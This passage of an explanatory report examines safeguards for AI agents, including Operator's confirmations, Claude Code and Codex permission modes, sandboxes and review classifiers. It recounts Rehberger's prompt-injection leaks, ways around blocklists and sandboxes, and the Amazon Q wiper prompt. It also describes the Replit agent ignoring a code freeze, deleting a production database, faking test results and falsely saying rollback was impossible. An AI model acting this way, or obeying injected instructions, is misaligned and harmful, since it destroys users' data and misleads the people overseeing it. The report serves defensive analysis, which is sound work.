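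OpenAI also said it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day after testers found new attacks in one session. It offered this as evidence of how fast it could respond. The 79% figure also suggests that the monitor missed about a fifth of the attempts until OpenAI had seen the new attacks.

### Rehberger's attack on Operator

In February 2025, Rehberger, who had taken over a computer through Claude four months earlier, published an attack on Operator in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. He planted instructions in a public post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and asked Operator to look into the post. Operator opened his account page on another site where he was signed in, copied his private email address, and typed it into a page he controlled. A similar attack on a travel site leaked an address and phone number.

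Operator usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form. *ChatGPT Operator* (Willison, 2025) explains that this didn't protect users from pages that send text to their owner while the visitor is still typing. Operator never asked for permission on such a page because it never took an action it had learned to ask about. When Rehberger tried to get Operator to change account settings, which requires pressing a button, it generally stopped and asked. On his first attempt, it changed his GitHub status without asking, but he could not reproduce this.

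The monitor interrupted some of Rehberger's tests. Most of its warnings said only that a website might contain conflicting instructions, without identifying either, so a user would have had little information to act on. Rehberger waited a few days to see whether the monitor had learned from the attacks it caught. It hadn't, and refined versions of the attacks often worked. He reported them to OpenAI, and about two weeks later they stopped working.

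Rehberger's demonstrations don't provide a success rate, but *RedTeamCUA* (2025), an independent benchmark, does. It ran each of its injection attacks on Operator three times. Operator's checks reduced the share of attacks that worked at least twice from 16.35% to 1.08%. An attacker needs only one success, so counting only attacks that worked at least twice understates the risk, but the checks clearly stopped most of these attacks. Rehberger got past them by noticing which actions triggered them and designing his attack to avoid those actions.

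### Confirmation scores since Operator

OpenAI has kept user confirmation in its later agents, and ChatGPT agent also kept watch mode. OpenAI has continued to publish scores for confirmation, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives them for several newer models.

| Model | Reported | Risky actions in general | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
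| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | July 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | July 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The general score has barely changed in 18 months, although the models have become far more capable. Differences of a point or two mean little. When OpenAI published ChatGPT agent's score, it listed the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, each more than a point below that version's original result. It also warned that the test underestimated the true rate because the grader had marked many correct responses as failures. Some of the 6 to 9% marked as failures may therefore be grading errors.

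The scores for payments are more reassuring, though GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% still means it did not ask the user first in about one test transaction out of 50.

OpenAI now puts the confirmation policy in the instructions the model receives at the start of a session, so the company can revise the policy without training a new model. Developers who build on the model can also set their own rules for when it should ask for confirmation.

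OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a more informative test. It measures how often something went wrong in simulated workplaces, with and without the confirmation policy, rather than how often the model asked. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
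|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made about 80% fewer unauthorised transactions but leaked data only 38% less often. The policy made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data. Astra without the policy did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with it, so on these tasks using a more careful model helped more than adding a rule about when to ask.

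### What a confirmation cannot catch

Leaks are probably hard to prevent with confirmations for the reason Rehberger found. A purchase has an obvious last step, and the agent can stop just before it, but private data can leak through an action that looks insignificant or in an extra line of a message the user wanted to send.

Even when the agent asks for approval, the user usually sees the agent's own account of what it is about to do. Operator wrongly told Fowler that his eggs had cost $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. If it had asked him before buying them, it might well have given him the same wrong price. In another of his tests, it missed a minus sign and reported that an internet plan cost $13 a month, when the page was offering $13 off his current bill. Confirmation doesn't apply to an error like that, because the agent only reads a page and reports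 back, and the user then acts on the wrong number.

*Mind the Web* (2025) found that injected text could exploit the same weakness, steering Operator without triggering an alert or a confirmation if the text looked like part of the user's task. Frequent confirmation requests can also lead people to approve by reflex. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a review of attacks on OpenClaw, calls this consent fatigue.

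Finally, asking before acting works only if the user is there to answer. *Mind the Web* reports that Operator was more likely to take sensitive actions without asking when users said they were stepping away and told it to take care of things. That is a natural instruction to give an agent, and companies increasingly sell agents to work while the user is away. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, "always-on" agents each with its own cloud computer.

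## Claude Code, Codex and the permissions given to coding agents

Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers, so it could do little damage beyond the websites its user had signed in to. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI usually runs on a programmer's own machine, with the programmer's permissions. Unless something limits it, it can open every file the programmer can open, run any installed program through the shell (which carries out typed commands), connect to any server the machine can reach, and use any credentials it finds.

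Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a few entries from the company's internal incident log. Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, not to an attacker.

### Rules and sandboxes

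Claude Code checks each tool call against rules that allow it, deny it, or require the user's approval. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If a company denies all commands for Amazon's cloud and a programmer adds a rule allowing one that only lists files, Claude Code still blocks that command, because a narrow permission can't override a broad denial. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so a persuasive web page can't change them.

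But a rule for a shell command matches only the command's text, and there are usually several ways to write a command that does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study, ShellSieve, that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

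OpenAI built Codex around a sandbox that the operating system enforces regardless of how a command is written. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate settings for the sandbox and for when Codex must stop and ask for approval. By default, commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and they can't use the network. Even inside the project, Codex can't write to the folder that stores the saved history, so a bad command could destroy unsaved changes but not earlier saved versions.

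Codex's web search returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live, which makes it harder to plant a prompt injection. The cloud version of Codex can use the network while it installs the project's dependencies. It then removes any secrets and, unless the user has allowed internet access, goes offline before the agent starts work.

These defaults restrict writing more than reading. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that can also make particular files unreadable, such as those containing passwords, and limit network access to a list of sites. In August 2026, OpenAI added a check that stops Codex from using credentials in a project the user hasn't marked as trusted (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

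Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user has to turn it on. Claude Code's main control is the permission mode, which determines what happens when no rule covers an action.

### One deletion in every mode

Suppose an agent runs out of disk space while building a program and tries to delete a folder of family photos elsewhere on the machine. The user never mentioned the folder and has no rule that covers it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's documentation imply the following outcomes:

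| Product and mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Also file edits and deletions inside the project | Claude Code asks, because the folder is outside the project |
| Claude Code, plan | Reading and exploring | A classifier reviews it, or the user does if auto mode is off |
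| Claude Code, auto | Whatever the classifier lets through | The classifier should block it |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Reading and actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The photos are gone |
| Codex, ask for approval | Edits and commands inside the project | Codex asks before leaving the sandbox |
| Codex, approve for me | The same | A second agent decides whether it may leave the sandbox |
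| Codex, sandbox on and approvals off | The same | The command fails |
| Codex, full access | Everything | The photos are gone |

In Claude Code's "don't ask" mode, the deletion fails without anyone judging it. The same happens in Codex when the sandbox is on and approvals are turned off. Both setups suit automated jobs, where nobody is there to answer a permission request. If the photos were inside the project folder, Codex's default sandbox would let the agent delete them without asking.

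According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, allow rules cannot approve a few disastrous deletions, such as wiping the user's whole home folder, if Claude Code recognises them. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks the user in a terminal session and blocks the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. Auto mode now does the same, although in September 2026 it still left the decision to the classifier.

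The check can miss commands written in unusual ways and doesn't cover every program that deletes files. Users can also turn the prompt off in bypass mode, with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

OpenAI's *permission modes* explains that users of the ChatGPT desktop app have to enable "approve for me" and "full access" in the settings before they can choose them. On the command line, a single option, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the sandbox and the approvals. The name of an older option, "full-auto", sounded just as reckless, but that option kept the sandbox on. Many people's scripts relied on it, and *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has now removed it.

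### Approval fatigue

Manual mode protects programmers who read each request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were accepting 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, up from the 93% Anthropic first reported. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

People could approve 97% of requests and still be reading them, because if only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a request to run tests does.

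Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

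The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than someone working on their own company's code. The vendor also used clearly dangerous commands, and real mistakes tend to be subtler, so they would be harder for both people and classifiers to catch. Still, the testers would have had to do several times better to match the classifier. They rejected only six commands that it allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

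This casts doubt on Operator's confirmations, which needed users to spot nearly 98% of the mistakes they were shown. If users spotted only 13.6%, the confirmations would prevent about one serious mistake in eight, though an unwanted purchase is easier to recognise than a bad shell command.

Users also respond to constant prompts by approving whole classes of commands in advance. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

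OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

A sandbox can eliminate most permission prompts, because the agent doesn't need approval for work that stays inside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, many for routine network requests or simple scripts.

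### Auto mode

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. It began as a research preview for Team customers. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for individual and Team subscriptions, and its November documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

Suppose a user asks Claude to clean up old branches, and Claude decides to delete several from the shared repository.

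1. Claude Code checks its rules. It sets aside any that would allow almost anything, such as permission to run every Python program, because the classifier would then never see the most dangerous commands.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without review, with a few exceptions. The user can undo most edits through the project's saved history. The deletion of shared branches is neither, so it goes to the classifier.
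3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks again and reasons about it. Here it should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
5. Claude receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

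The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. This prevents Claude's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and it keeps most injected text out of the classifier's input. Auto mode's injection scanner checks that text, but it only adds a warning for Claude.

If Claude cancels job number 123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or made it up, because so much is left out.

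Anthropic published these error rates for the first version:

| Test | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode usable, because the quick check alone would wrongly block about one call in 12. But it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check would have blocked. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

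In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history.

An independent benchmark, AmPermBench, focused on vague requests like that one and found far more misses. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the overreaching actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70.3% of those that did.

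The two miss rates are hard to compare. The benchmark used 128 scenarios, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and relied on another Claude model, with human checks, to decide which actions had gone too far. It also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and its rules. The miss rate should be well below 81% for a programmer who gives precise instructions, but it may be higher than 17% for one who types "sort out the old jobs" on a shared system.

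Anthropic has since reported that it hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier, and that it used the successful attacks to improve it. The reported miss rate across Apollo's attacks, including attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose their mode and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

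### Codex's second agent

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user, but the feature doesn't expand what the sandbox allows.

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

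The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories, but 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletion. OpenAI thought most of the additional misses weren't serious. It also found that attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it doesn't expect such a system to ever offer firm guarantees.

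Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code and Codex in July 2026, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each model. None of the attacks worked on Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With the safeguards off, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, but the choice of model mattered more than the choice of reviewer. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

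### What each control can guarantee

| Control | What it guarantees | How it fails | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing | The model ignores them, or loses them in a long session | None |
| Approval by the user | The action waits for an answer | The user approves without understanding | Work stops until someone answers |
| Classifier | Nothing, though it blocks many dangerous actions | It misjudges what the user wanted, or never sees the action | A short delay and some wrong blocks |
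| Sandbox | Commands can't reach past its limits, unless it has a bug | The harm happens inside the limits, or the user opens a gap | None inside it, but work that needs more access stops |

Anthropic's auto mode makes written instructions somewhat stronger. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that Claude shouldn't send its changes to the shared repository, auto mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block the action. But the classifier relies on rereading the conversation each time, so the block can be lost if the instruction disappears when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

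A sandbox offers the strongest guarantee of the four, but it doesn't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. If a programmer gives the agent network access to the company's servers and leaves the database password in the project folder, the sandbox won't stop the agent from deleting every customer's records, though a classifier might.

The sandbox may also be easy to leave. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry doesn't need the user's approval. A stricter setting prevents these retries. Bugs are another way around the harness's limits. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor without using any mode that removes permissions.

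The two products combine these controls differently. In Codex, the sandbox handles most actions and the reviewer checks only requests to leave it, so a harmful command that stays inside would never be reviewed. Claude Code's classifier reviews much more, but unless the user has turned on the sandbox, there may be no other control to stop a harmful action the classifier misses. Using both the sandbox and the classifier is safest, and Anthropic's documentation recommends this as an extra layer of defence but doesn't require it. The choice of harness also affects how often an agent oversteps, which researchers have begun to measure.

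### The case for full access

People who turn off every restriction mostly want the agent to finish its work. If an agent running overnight stops at midnight to ask whether it may download a file, it sits idle until someone answers in the morning. Trębacz and colleagues, who work on Codex's safeguards, agree that the default restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

The prompts can also be useless. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes being asked to approve eight-line commands that look like gibberish. A user who can't judge a command gains little from being asked to approve it, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that most people wouldn't catch a bad one. On this view, full access gives up very little safety and saves hours.

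Not all users agree. A programmer who posted *Approval mode disappeared from Codex IDE extension?* on OpenAI's forum wanted the approval setting back for "peace-of-mind" that the agent would not make unauthorised changes while unsupervised.

Full access removes the sandbox as well as the approval prompts. Its supporters are right that a tired human is a poor safeguard, but the sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. It allowed 93% of the actions in OpenAI's sample without a prompt, and Auto-review handles most of the rest, so full access would save little more time. OpenAI's own staff seem to have accepted the remaining delay in exchange for keeping these safeguards, since by April 2026 most of their use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, was in Auto-review mode.

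Full access makes more sense inside a disposable container or virtual machine, the only place Anthropic recommends using bypass mode. The user then avoids permission prompts while the container or virtual machine still limits the damage, as long as it holds nothing valuable. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal anything in the container, including the credentials Codex uses. With full access on an ordinary laptop, nothing outside the model prevents it from deleting files by mistake, as GPT-5.6 Sol did to some Codex users in 2026.

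## The Replit agent that deleted a production database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live data of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Replit sells the agent largely to people who can't program, while people who run Claude Code or Codex are mostly programmers and can choose a stricter permission mode. A Replit user describes an app in a browser window, and the agent writes the code, sets up a database and publishes the app on Replit's servers.

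Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies. He wanted to see whether he could build a commercial app around a database of business contacts in 30 days by vibe coding, which means describing what you want and leaving the code to the AI. According to The Stack, his agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. He posted about the project on X almost every day, so the public account of what went wrong is unusually full, but most of it comes from him.

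### Day by day

Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, assembled a timeline from Lemkin's posts, and press reports fill in some of the gaps:

- **10–12 July:** Lemkin started the project and was delighted with it. He spent about 80% of his time clicking around the app to find bugs.
- **13 July, day 4:** The app stopped working, and Lemkin found himself fixing the same problems repeatedly. The agent added made-up people to the database and overwrote the database without asking.
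- **14–15 July:** The agent made up more data. Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to protect the parts that worked.
- **16 July, day 7:** The agent admitted that it had faked test results by writing fixed values into the code in place of real data. Lemkin told it to freeze the code and went to bed.
- **17 July, day 8:** The agent kept ignoring the freeze. By the end of the day it had deleted the production database.
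- **18 July, day 9:** Lemkin posted the news with screenshots of the agent's replies. The agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore the database. He found that it could.
- **20 July:** Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable.

Some reports date the deletion to day 9, when Lemkin announced it, but he wrote that it happened "yesterday" in the post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). Reports also differ on who recovered the data. Gil writes in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin did it himself. Fast Company credits Replit, in a passage quoted in the Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

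### The invented users came first

According to the timeline, the database already contained invented people on 13 July, four days before the agent deleted it. Gil also reports them "by day four". Many retellings instead say that the agent invented users after the deletion to hide what it had done. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), for example, puts the events in that order.

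The confusion probably began with Lemkin's day 8 post, in which he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs in the app with fake data and fake reports. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* places that post before the ones about the deletion.

The best-known detail, a database of 4,000 fictional people, is harder to date. It comes from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) lists it among the agent's errors without saying when the agent created it. The 4,000 may include the people invented on 13 July, or the agent may have added them later. Neither possibility suggests that the agent meant them to replace the deleted records.

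Lemkin said that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion. The clearest published example is its claim about rollback, but that claim made the damage sound worse than it was, which would be an odd way to hide a deletion. Masad's simpler explanation was that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documentation. Without it, a model may well give an answer that is true of many other databases, where deleted data can't be recovered without a backup.

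The false claim was still dangerous, because a user who believed it might have started again from nothing while the data remained in a checkpoint. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says the claim nearly prevented the recovery.

### Who vouches for what

The Stack pointed out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Both sides support some parts of the story, but the only source for others is the agent's own output.

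| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Lemkin and Masad |
| Development and live use shared one database | SaaStr and Replit |
| The agent ignored a freeze | Lemkin, with screenshots of the agent agreeing; Masad acknowledged the "code freeze" problem in general |
| The agent wrongly said that rollback was impossible | Lemkin; Masad's remark about missing documentation fits |
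| The agent created 4,000 fictional people | Lemkin |
| The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent; SaaStr later gave the same figures |
| The agent ran a particular command after its queries came back empty | The agent |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent |

Masad's confirmation is strong evidence that the deletion happened, because he had every reason to dispute it if he could. He promised a post-mortem to determine exactly how it happened.

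### Why "I panicked" is weak evidence

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and repeated nearly every word of the question. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". He also asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, and it answered 95.

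The model generates these replies the same way it generates all its text, by producing a likely continuation of its prompt. Here the prompt contains the earlier conversation, some record of the model's tool calls, and a message from an angry user asking what it has done. The model's training data includes many apologies for mistakes at work, and people who write them often say they panicked.

Such a reply can be reliable about which command the model ran, because the model can read its tool calls if they are still in the prompt. But the tool calls don't include the reason the model chose the command, and the model has no separate memory of choosing it. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated the problem in 2025 with simple arithmetic. Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but its internal activity showed that it had used another method.

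Lemkin's agent also got some of its confession wrong. It said that it had destroyed all versions of the database, which the rollback disproved within a day or so. That claim was just as confident and contrite as its statement about panicking, so it is inconsistent to treat the claim as a lie and the statement about panicking as an insight into the agent's motives.

The same caution applies to the faked tests. JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025), a reprint of a ZDNET article, reports that Lemkin asked Claude 4 about them and its answer described them as "deliberate fabrication". According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), he said in the LinkedIn video that the AI had finally admitted lying on purpose. Fake test results are a safety problem whatever caused them, because they mislead the user. But an agent told to get an app working may fake a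 result because that is the easiest way to make a test pass, and a later admission of guilt isn't enough to tell whether it intended to deceive.

Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* quotes the agent as "panicking in response to empty queries". The remark about empty queries is more useful than the one about panic because it can be checked. If the queries did come back empty before the agent ran its command, either the queries were faulty or the data was already missing. In the second case, the agent would have confessed to the wrong command. Replit's logs could show which happened.

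Replit could then test whether empty query results helped cause the deletion by restoring a copy of the project to the moment before it and running the agent from there many times, with empty results in some runs and normal results in others. If the agent deleted the data much more often after empty results, those results would be part of the cause, regardless of what the agent had said about its feelings.

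### A freeze that existed only in the conversation

Software teams freeze their code before a launch or while they investigate a fault. When a team enforces the freeze properly, the server that holds the code rejects everyone's changes until someone lifts the freeze. Lemkin could only type his freeze into the chat, where it became part of the agent's prompt. The agent kept its tools and its access to the database.

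SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings that he typed in capital letters during freezes. But The Register's account of the video mentions the warnings alongside the fictional people, so it isn't certain what each one forbade.

A typed freeze can also leave unclear what is still allowed. Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages on the day of the deletion, so he presumably wanted changes for part of that day. The agent had to work out from the conversation whether the freeze applied to its next action. That ambiguity might explain an unwanted page edit, but no request to improve the pages could have authorized deleting the records.

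The greater weakness was that Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live customer data. The agent said it had run an ordinary command for making a database's structure match the code, but here that command could reach the only live copy.

Replit could have given the agent a separate database to experiment on, or read-only access to the live data. Both precautions are common, and either would have protected the records even if the agent had ignored every warning.

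The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It doubted that a week-old experiment counted as "production", and it noted that Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback reversed database changes. The second criticism is fair, and Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him. But he said that he had never given the agent permission to touch the production database and hadn't known that it had permission. Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding, and its customers could hardly be expected to ask whether the test and live versions of their app shared data.

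The shared database may also have helped save the data. The guide said a rollback affected the whole development environment, and in Lemkin's case that included the live records.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced on 20 July that Replit had begun separating development and production databases. He also promised a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code, and a fix to make the agent search Replit's documentation. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund. Lemkin, who had written two days earlier that he would never trust Replit again, called the changes "mega improvements" and kept using Replit.

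Separating the development and production databases is the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Replit's *Development and production* now says that the agent can't modify the production database. For most apps, it can view live data through a read-only copy. The agent's sessions connect to the development database, so running the same command today would normally damage only test data.

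A mistake can still reach the live database when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database. If the agent removed a column during development, publishing can delete that column and its data from production. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try the app on a copy, and waits for approval. This protects a user who understands the warning, but Replit's typical customer may not know what the column was for.

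The restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages. If a user connects an app to an outside database and stores its credential in the project, the agent may be able to change live data there. Copying an older app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data until Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026.

By early September, Replit had introduced the promised planning feature, Plan mode, which lets users ask questions and make plans without modifying code or data (Replit, 2025). SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. A user can stay in Plan mode while nothing needs to change, but to fix one page they have to let the agent build again, and they can then protect everything else only by asking the agent to leave it alone.

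Replit's *Plan vs build mode* instead describes users asking for a plan in plain language "without a separate mode" and saying explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. If that instruction is the only safeguard, the agent could still make changes, as it did during Lemkin's freeze.

### The folder that didn't exist

The same month, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, lost a user's files without breaking any instruction. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying it out, asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. If the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can instead give the moved file the folder's name. Each file would then have overwritten the one before it, leaving only the last.

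Gemini CLI also produced a dramatic apology, but Gupta's explanation relies instead on the commands and how Windows handles them, which other people can test.

Safeguards like a separate database or a firmer freeze have no equivalent here, because Gupta wanted the agent to move his files. If it had asked him to confirm, the request would have looked reasonable and he probably would have approved it. The agent needed to check that the folder existed before moving anything into it. The harness could also have blocked overwrites, or saved a copy of his files first so that Gupta could recover them, as Lemkin recovered his records.

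## Attacks in 2025 that used developers' own coding agents

No attacker was involved when Lemkin and Gupta lost their data, but in July and August 2025, attackers twice put instructions for coding agents into software that programmers already trusted. One set of instructions was to wipe the computer, and the other was to look for files worth stealing.

Both were supply-chain attacks, which criminals had used for years, but these two needed very little malicious code. A program that steals passwords normally needs code to find them, which its author has to write without having seen the victims' computers. By mid-2025 many programmers had installed an agent that could do the searching. Malware could start the agent with its permission prompts off and give it a request in plain English, and the agent would work out the commands. Koi, a company that analyses malicious editor extensions, argued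 that this made the malware much less predictable, since an ordinary malicious extension can do only what its author programmed.

This kind of malware is already running on the machine and can enter its request where the user would, so it doesn't need a prompt injection. The harness then passes the request to the model as a user message. This also weakens safeguards that rely on user messages, such as auto mode's classifier.

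### How a stranger's text got into an Amazon release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). One version is an extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension's source code is public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request. This is normally safe because someone at AWS has to accept the change before it becomes part of the product.

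The attacker didn't need anyone to accept it:

1. AWS used its own service, CodeBuild, to build proposed changes automatically. Building a change can mean running code that a stranger wrote.
2. The build machine's memory held the token that CodeBuild used to connect to GitHub. According to AWS (2025), the attacker extracted it.
3. The token allowed its holder to change the source code as well as read it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls it "inappropriately scoped". On 13 July the attacker used this access to add malicious code directly.
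4. The attacker arranged for the code to enter only the official build, so AWS's tests never ran it. AWS released it on 17 July as part of version 1.84.0.

When someone opened the editor, the code was supposed to start Amazon's command-line agent without permission prompts. The agent would then receive instructions to restore the computer to a near-factory state and delete whatever it could reach in the user's AWS account. If a programmer was signed in to an employer's account, that could have included the company's stored data.

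SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension. This total covers the period since its launch, including installs later removed, and AWS hasn't said how many people received version 1.84.0. The attack also needed the command-line agent, a separate program that some users of the extension wouldn't have had. The number of computers at risk was therefore probably well below 964,000.

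Sources disagree about how long the exposure lasted. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that AWS began investigating on 23 July and released a clean version the next day. But Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* cites public GitHub records showing that the clean version came out early on 19 July, about 31 hours after the bad one. Three people had reviewed the removal of the malicious code, which Zenity found unusual for this project.

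The GitHub timestamps are better evidence than the press account. If they are right, AWS had probably noticed the problem by 18 July, but it didn't publish a warning until 23 July, the day 404 Media published *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Anyone who hadn't updated in the meantime still had the malicious code without knowing it.

### Why AWS said nobody was harmed

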